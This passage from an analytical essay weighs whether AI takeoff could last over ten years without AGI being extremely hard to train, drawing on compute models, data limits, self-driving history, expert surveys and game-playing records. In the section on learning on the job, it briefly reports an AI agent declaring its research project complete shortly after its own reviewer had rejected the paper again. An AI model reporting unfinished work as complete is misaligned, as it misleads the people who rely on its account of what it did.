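6. how much the remaining human tasks hold research back
7. how far longer thinking can replace training

The training requirement ranks first partly because it affects how fast AI advances during takeoff as well as how far it has to advance. If AGI is easy to train, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, and developers can raise that share quickly. Davidson found that this accounts for most of the takeoffs shorter than a year.

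Four of the seven inputs concern how fast research turns effort into progress and how much AI adds to it, and none of the four measures how hard AGI is to develop. Changing one input at a time also can't show the combined effect of several unfavourable inputs, as in the 27-year scenario. Epoch AI calls the analysis superficial.

If the training requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap between 20%-AI and AGI makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. This is because 20%-AI arrives earlier, which gives partly capable AI more time to help develop AGI. People who expect a long takeoff therefore don't have to expect AGI late.

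This result holds only if nothing else changes. Whatever makes the gap wide might also make AI less helpful. With a gap of seven orders of magnitude, a tighter bottleneck from the remaining human tasks (ρ of −1.25 instead of −0.5) and no option of longer thinking, AGI arrives later than with Davidson's best guesses.

### Later models

Later models start and stop the clock at different points, so their results can't simply be set beside Davidson's.

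*GATE* (2025) instead makes investment depend on expected earnings, with adjustment costs that make rapid expansion more expensive. It models the whole economy and doesn't define a takeoff, but one could count the years from 20% to 100% automation. High adjustment costs, a wide gap or poor returns to research would all lengthen that interval, even without a very high training requirement. However, the model tends towards a fast takeoff, as its $25 trillion of immediate investment suggests.

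Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts from the point where AI can do all AI research. Davidson thinks AI will probably reach that point before it can do everything else, so the paper covers the last part of takeoff and what follows. It estimates that algorithms would at first improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and that there is about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate. If algorithms had been improving by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, an eightfold speed-up sustained for a year would improve them by four orders of magnitude.

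Even this model allows the end of a takeoff to be very slow. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns to research, with a median of 1.2. At returns of 0.4, cumulative research must grow nearly sixfold to double efficiency, which only doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Each doubling therefore takes about 2.8 times as long as the last. If progress starts at twice the old pace, the first doubling takes about half a year, the second 18 months, the third over four years and the fourth 12 years.

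A takeoff with two OOMs still to go when AI took over research could then last for decades, unless developers kept adding chips. Poor returns would make it slow, and AGI might need no more than an ordinary amount of compute by Davidson's standards. This case is extreme because it combines the lowest returns in the range with the smallest initial speed-up and no growth in chips. In practice, chips would keep improving, and even 0.4 OOMs a year from more and better chips would cover two OOMs in five years.

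The AI Futures Project's model, also from 2025, measures takeoff over a different interval, from when AI can take over all the coding at an AI company to superintelligence. Ten years between those points could include several years after AI had reached human level at everything, so a long takeoff by this measure wouldn't necessarily exceed Davidson's bound.

### Can the model support the claim?

One objection to the Full Takeoff Model's inputs is that they are too optimistic about research in parallel. With the standard setting, doubling the research effort multiplies useful input by about 1.6 (2^0.7). The true figure may be lower, because rival companies keep secrets from each other and repeat each other's work, and much of the money comes from investors who know little about the technology. With an extreme setting, where doubling the effort multiplies useful input by only 1.07 (2^0.1),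 full automation moves from 2040 to 2045.

Secrecy and uninformed investors are common in other industries too, so they don't obviously justify such an extreme setting for AI. The penalty also doesn't fit every kind of automation. If AI doubles the speed at which each researcher works, there are no extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. Finally, the five years are a delay in reaching full automation, and any part of that delay that comes before 20%-AI doesn't lengthen takeoff.

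The same is true of other possible setbacks. Suppose a war stopped chip production in Taiwan and manufacturers elsewhere took 20 months to catch up. If this happened during a five-year takeoff, the takeoff would still last less than seven years. If it happened earlier, it would mainly delay the start of takeoff. Automation might also add less to economic growth than the model assumes, leaving less money for chips, though investors could make up for this by putting a larger share of world output into AI.

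A deeper problem is that the model leaves out new kinds of work. It treats AI as able to do everything once it can do every cognitive task that people did in 2020. But if people move into new jobs that AI isn't good at, some human work will remain at that point and keep holding back growth. The training requirement could include the new jobs, but it would then rise during takeoff by an amount that depends on how long takeoff lasts, and the model can't represent that.

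The remark about 1e38 FLOP has a similar problem. Davidson found it hard to produce a long takeoff in the model, but this is evidence about the real world only if the model includes the main ways a long takeoff could happen. The 10,000 simulations vary the inputs but all use the same equations, so the percentiles reflect uncertainty about the inputs, not about whether the equations are right.

Suppose AI automates a fifth of cognitive work quite easily, but the remaining tasks lack good training data. Progress disappoints investors, spending falls, and it takes 15 years to collect the data and automate the rest. AGI might need only a moderate amount of compute in this scenario. The Full Takeoff Model can't represent it under any settings, because data isn't one of the inputs and the simulated investors never lose interest once they have recognised AI's potential. Davidson listed the omission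 of data and investors' incentives among the model's limitations. The absence of this kind of long takeoff from his results is therefore not evidence about how likely it is.

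## Obstacles that compute does not measure

After developers build AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive work, they might run short of something that more chips don't supply, such as practice material for certain jobs. AGI could then take decades to develop even if training it took little effective compute. Such an obstacle lengthens takeoff only if it blocks much of the remaining work but not the first fifth. If it blocks the first fifth too, it delays the start of takeoff without lengthening it.

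### Data and places to practise

Besides data, Davidson's model leaves out *environments*, the simulated settings in which an AI practises a task and receives a score. Davidson thought these omissions could make his estimates too short or too long, depending on how fast developers can produce more data and environments.

A rough calculation shows how much the supply of data could matter. A training run with 100 times the compute uses about ten times the data, so crossing four OOMs with physical compute alone would take 100 times as much data. If the supply of data for some kind of work doubles every two years, growing it 100-fold takes 13 years. If better algorithms provide half of the four OOMs without needing more data, the supply only has to grow tenfold, which takes under seven years.

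Compute can produce training data for programming and mathematics. A model attempts millions of problems, software checks the answers, and the model is trained on the correct ones. This doesn't work for a negotiation whose result appears after a year, or for a business plan whose quality experts would disagree about. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) note in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents have made progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but that these tasks are only a narrow part of research.

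Scarce data would lengthen takeoff if well-documented, checkable tasks make up at least a fifth of cognitive work. Nobody has measured that share, or how fast data for the other tasks is growing.

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten's (2023) review of Davidson's study objected more broadly that compute is only an intermediate measure. To use ten times more compute, engineers must first get chips in separate data centres to work together, and find and clean much more data. But training runs have kept growing quickly, so engineers have solved these problems so far.

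### Learning on the job

A new accountant spends months learning which clients pay late and which figures the boss distrusts. Developers normally fix a language model's internal settings before releasing it, so the model has this kind of information only if someone puts it in its instructions or notes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that this inability to learn on the job was one of the main shortcomings of current models. He also mentioned weak computer use and poor handling of images and other media, and expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve.

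In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe how such weaknesses affect long projects. They had six AI agents try to produce four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at an experimental venue that required AI first authors. The agents repeatedly lost track of earlier work, drifted from the plan under pressure and fell back on defaults from their training data.

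More compute doesn't necessarily fix this. In the tests on two unpublished NeurIPS papers, agents each had $3,000 to spend, but the two main runs used only $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World. One agent declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its whole budget in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. These are only a few runs, and training on longer projects might teach later models to manage a budget.

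Karpathy's forecast implies a late AGI more than a long takeoff. With the missing pieces in place by about 2035, takeoff can exceed ten years only if AI could already automate a fifth of cognitive work by 2025, which the evidence from late 2026 makes unlikely.

### Reliability and self-driving cars

Self-driving is the standard example of early success followed by decades of further work. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while a person worked the pedals. Waymo started the first driverless taxi service open to the public 25 years later, in October 2020, near Phoenix. By 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, but people still did nearly all of the world's driving.

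To a driver, progress in self-driving could seem to stop. One Tesla owner wrote on Astral Codex Ten in June 2023 that the software had improved very quickly for a couple of years and then become no more useful over the next three. This is one driver's impression, but it fits Karpathy's "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that rate, a job that needs four more nines would take another seven to ten years.

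Two things weaken the comparison with takeoff. A car that needs an attentive person in the driver's seat saves little labour, so by Davidson's definition AI couldn't readily drive in 1995, or for a long time afterwards. Much of the 25 years therefore resembles the period before takeoff. Driverless cars also had to wait for far more computing power and for modern machine learning, so their history doesn't show that more compute couldn't have shortened the delay.

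Progress on software tasks suggests that AI systems can now add nines of reliability faster. If a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, cutting that chance tenfold adds one nine and makes every time horizon ten times longer. The 50% horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 13 months later. On this assumption, one nine took 11 months or less, and at that rate four more would take less than four years. The faster rate may apply only to work like programming, because driving offers fewer chances to retry and its dangerous situations are too rare to practise often.

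### Knowledge that takes years to collect

Some knowledge comes only from waiting. For example, cleverer researchers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for six years. Such waits mostly slow AI's effects rather than the development of AGI, because AGI only has to match a human professional, who also has to wait for the trial.

Testing the AI itself can also lengthen takeoff. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A thousand would need 15 months, so developers can shorten this kind of test by spending more.

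If a surgery's complications appear only after ten years, adding more assistants doesn't shorten the wait to observe them. If firms can't responsibly use AI for a task until they have such evidence, the task fails the one-year limit that Davidson includes in "readily", even if the AI is already good enough. But Davidson's 100% means approximately all tasks, so these tasks would have to be common to delay full automation by much.

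### The need for new methods

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, doesn't think larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. In his view they lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to reason and plan. He proposes training systems to make abstract predictions about how the world changes instead of predicting the next word. Davidson's framework assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, so if LeCun is right, the framework leaves out the main difficulty.

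The wait for a new method could depend more on luck than on spending. Suppose researchers make the required kind of discovery once a decade on average and are equally likely to make it at any time. The chance that they are still waiting after ten years is 37%. If AI makes research three times as fast, the chance falls to 5%. If AGI needs two such discoveries, one after the other, the chance is 74% without the speedup and 20% with it.

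LeCun's view leads to a long takeoff only if language models can do a fifth of cognitive work without the missing method. If they can't, that method has to be developed before takeoff begins, and it might then automate most work quickly. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, so he disagrees with people who expect AGI soon more about how it will be developed than about when.

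Forecasts based on what current methods lack have often been wrong. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 prediction by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that computerisation would depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. Systems that learn from data made the prediction obsolete. This record weakens the case that today's gaps will last, but it also partly supports LeCun, because it took new methods to prove the earlier forecasts wrong.

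### Erdil's case for several decades

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in April 2025 that AI would probably take about 20 years to automate all remote work, and gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He estimated that people earn around $20 trillion a year worldwide for work they could do remotely, and asked when AI revenue would reach that level. If the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at a steady percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

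Erdil expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has since doubled at most twice more in real terms. In his central projection, the growth rate of AI revenue falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

That projection gives a rough length for takeoff. Suppose revenue starts at $100 billion a year and AI can automate a fifth of remote work when revenue reaches $4 trillion. The remaining growth, from $4 trillion to $20 trillion, then takes about 60% of the total time, or 12 of Erdil's 20 years. Without the slowdown, the same growth takes two to three years. However, revenue measures what customers buy, so during part of the 12 years customers could be slowly adopting AI that can already do the work.

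Another of his arguments, based on the number of chips needed to run AI, gives a different answer. He assumed that automating all remote work would take at least as much computation as the brains of the people now doing it. NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4e21 operations a second at the end of 2024, compared with perhaps 1e25 for all human brains. With $10 trillion of spending a year, the world's data centres could reach 1e26 in 20 years. If growth were steady, they would go from a fifth of the brains' total to all of it in just over three years, so takeoff would be short even though automation would come late.

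The second calculation probably underestimates the length of takeoff, for a reason Erdil himself gives. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents do. The tasks AI does first need comparatively few chips, so 20%-AI could arrive well before chips have a fifth of the total computing power of human brains.

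His view is therefore a plausible account of how a takeoff could last more than ten years without an enormous training run. It depends on investment slowing, which hasn't happened yet.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different claim from Erdil, with whom they are often grouped. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they predict slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view.

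The path from invention to impact can be divided into four stages. First developers build a capable model, then they turn it into a useful product, then users learn to work with it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Users can also be slow to make even simple changes. Almost a year after OpenAI released models in ChatGPT that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

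Someone could accept all of this and still accept Davidson's ten-year bound, because his bound is about what AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will soon automate its own development. They think many basic research problems remain and that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. This suggests that AGI will arrive late, but they give no dates for calculating the length of takeoff.

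They also say that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) kept this condition in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. The measured speed-up at Anthropic makes that condition more important, but people still direct the work there, so the speed-up is not yet the discontinuity he describes.

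### What surveys of experts imply

Expert surveys usually ask when AI will be able to do every task, not how long it will take to get there from a fifth of tasks. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The corresponding date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, although a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions is a reason not to read much into either date.

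If full automation arrives in 2047 and 20%-AI arrives before 2037, takeoff lasts more than ten years. AI can probably already do between 2% and 20% of cognitive work, so 20%-AI seems likely to arrive before 2037, and anyone who trusts the 2047 date should expect a long takeoff. But most of the progress that makes an early start plausible came after the researchers answered, and they might now give an earlier date for full automation too.

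Forecasts of economic growth are even less direct evidence. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as Erdil's median for US growth above 5% a year, more than a decade after he expected AI to be able to do all remote work. The extra time is not evidence about capabilities takeoff.

### How long AI took to master games

In some games, AI took decades to get from the level of a beginner to beyond the best human player. The organisation AI Impacts collected the dates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, did the same for Go:

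| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |

The early dates are uncertain. The one for chess comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. Some skills also took less time. According to AI Impacts, StarCraft took about 20 years, and image classification took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

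Davidson considered this history one of the best arguments for a slow takeoff and suggested several ways to reconcile it with his estimates. The gap between partial and full automation may be at the high end of his range, which would mean AGI is hard to develop. Progress in games may have been slow because investment grew less, programmers wrote many of the rules by hand, and AI didn't help with the research. People who earn money from a game span a much narrower range of skill than all players, and paid work is what matters for takeoff. The gap may also be narrower in the wider economy than in games, for instance because firms can't easily automate part of a job.

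If we look only at professionals, AI crossed the range of human skill much faster in Go than in chess. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015 and beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, less than two years later. In 1983, a chess computer called Belle reached master level, which is about where AI Impacts places professionals. The best chess programs became superhuman 23 years later.

Slow growth of inputs explains much of those 23 years. If chess computers doubled in speed every two years, they gained about 3.5 OOMs over that period. Grace found in an earlier study that in several fields, better algorithms contributed between half as much as hardware and the same amount. If that also held for chess, the professional range was about five to seven OOMs wide. Developers would cross it in four to six years at the recent pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, but would need 17 to 23 years at 0.3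 OOMs a year. So chess fits a combination of Davidson's first two explanations. The gap was wider than his best guess of four OOMs, but slow progress was the main cause of the delay.

### Can money and automation remove the obstacles?

Davidson expected rising investment and AI's help with research to increase the supply of data in some of the same ways as the supply of compute. Once 20%-AI could earn trillions, companies could pay professionals to record their work, put more test cars on the road and build thousands of simulated offices, which AI could write. But he noted that, unlike the inputs in his model, the amount of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

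Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that an AI model might train its own successor without human help within a year or two, at least for a model behind the frontier. Such a system would still need information from outside the data centre to learn what makes a good negotiator or a safe anaesthetist.

AI helps least where the obstacle is waiting for real-world results. Suppose the work left after 20%-AI would take people 15 years, including five spent waiting. If AI makes the other ten years of work three times as fast, the total falls to a little over eight years. With ten years of waiting instead of five, it falls only to just under 12. The reply also holds only if AI is good at the research it has to speed up. If AI can't yet choose promising directions, it will help least with the discoveries LeCun thinks are missing.

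Rapid progress on recent benchmarks is the best evidence that the remaining tasks are not as hard as they look. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. If the odds of success keep multiplying at that rate, the success rate will reach 90% in about 15 more months, and each further step, to 99% and then 99.9%, will take another nine or ten months. An extrapolation from two points is fragile, but the scores show AI improving within months at whole projects, not just short tasks.

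Benchmarks mostly miss the tasks that pose these obstacles. A benchmark needs tasks that someone can specify in advance and grade soon afterwards, so it leaves out jobs that depend on a year of experience in one workplace or on results that take a decade to appear. High scores make it less likely that a large amount of ordinary digital work will remain beyond AI. But they provide little evidence about how long the slowest remaining tasks will take to automate, and those tasks determine when takeoff ends.

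### Is the claim true by definition?

If "very hard to develop" means "takes a long time to develop after 20%-AI", then a takeoff of more than ten years requires AGI to be very hard to develop by definition. Davidson came close to this definition when he inferred that 100%-AI is hard to develop if ten years of fast progress isn't enough to reach it. That inference is hard to deny if one agrees that progress will be fast.

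The claim could be proved false, because he set his figure of 1e38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms before anyone knew how long takeoff would last. A 13-year takeoff that ended with AGI trained with 1e34 FLOP would contradict the claim. So would a 15-year takeoff in which developers spent most of the time collecting data and then trained AGI with 1e33 FLOP.

The second case is open to dispute even with the fixed figure. Davidson's definition gives the experts of 2020 only two to five years to experiment. They couldn't have collected 15 years of data in that time, so arguably 1e33 FLOP would not have been enough for them. They might have replaced the missing data by simulating the world in enormous detail, which could take far more than 1e38 FLOP, or perhaps no amount would have been enough. Either way, a defender of the claim could count AGI as very hard, and the takeoff would no longer be a counterexample.

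Nobody can run that experiment, so the claim is most useful when the training requirement refers to compute that developers could have turned into AGI with the data they had. Other obstacles then need their own measures, also chosen in advance, such as recorded hours of expert work, miles driven without a death or the number of new methods required. Davidson suggested a first step, a combined "FLOP-data gap" that developers could close with either more compute or better data and environments. Someone could then predict that a takeoff of more than ten years requires AGI to be hard by at least one of these measures. That prediction would cover more of the ways AGI could be hard, but we could infer less from it about how long takeoff will last, because nobody yet has trend data for most of these quantities as good as the data for compute.
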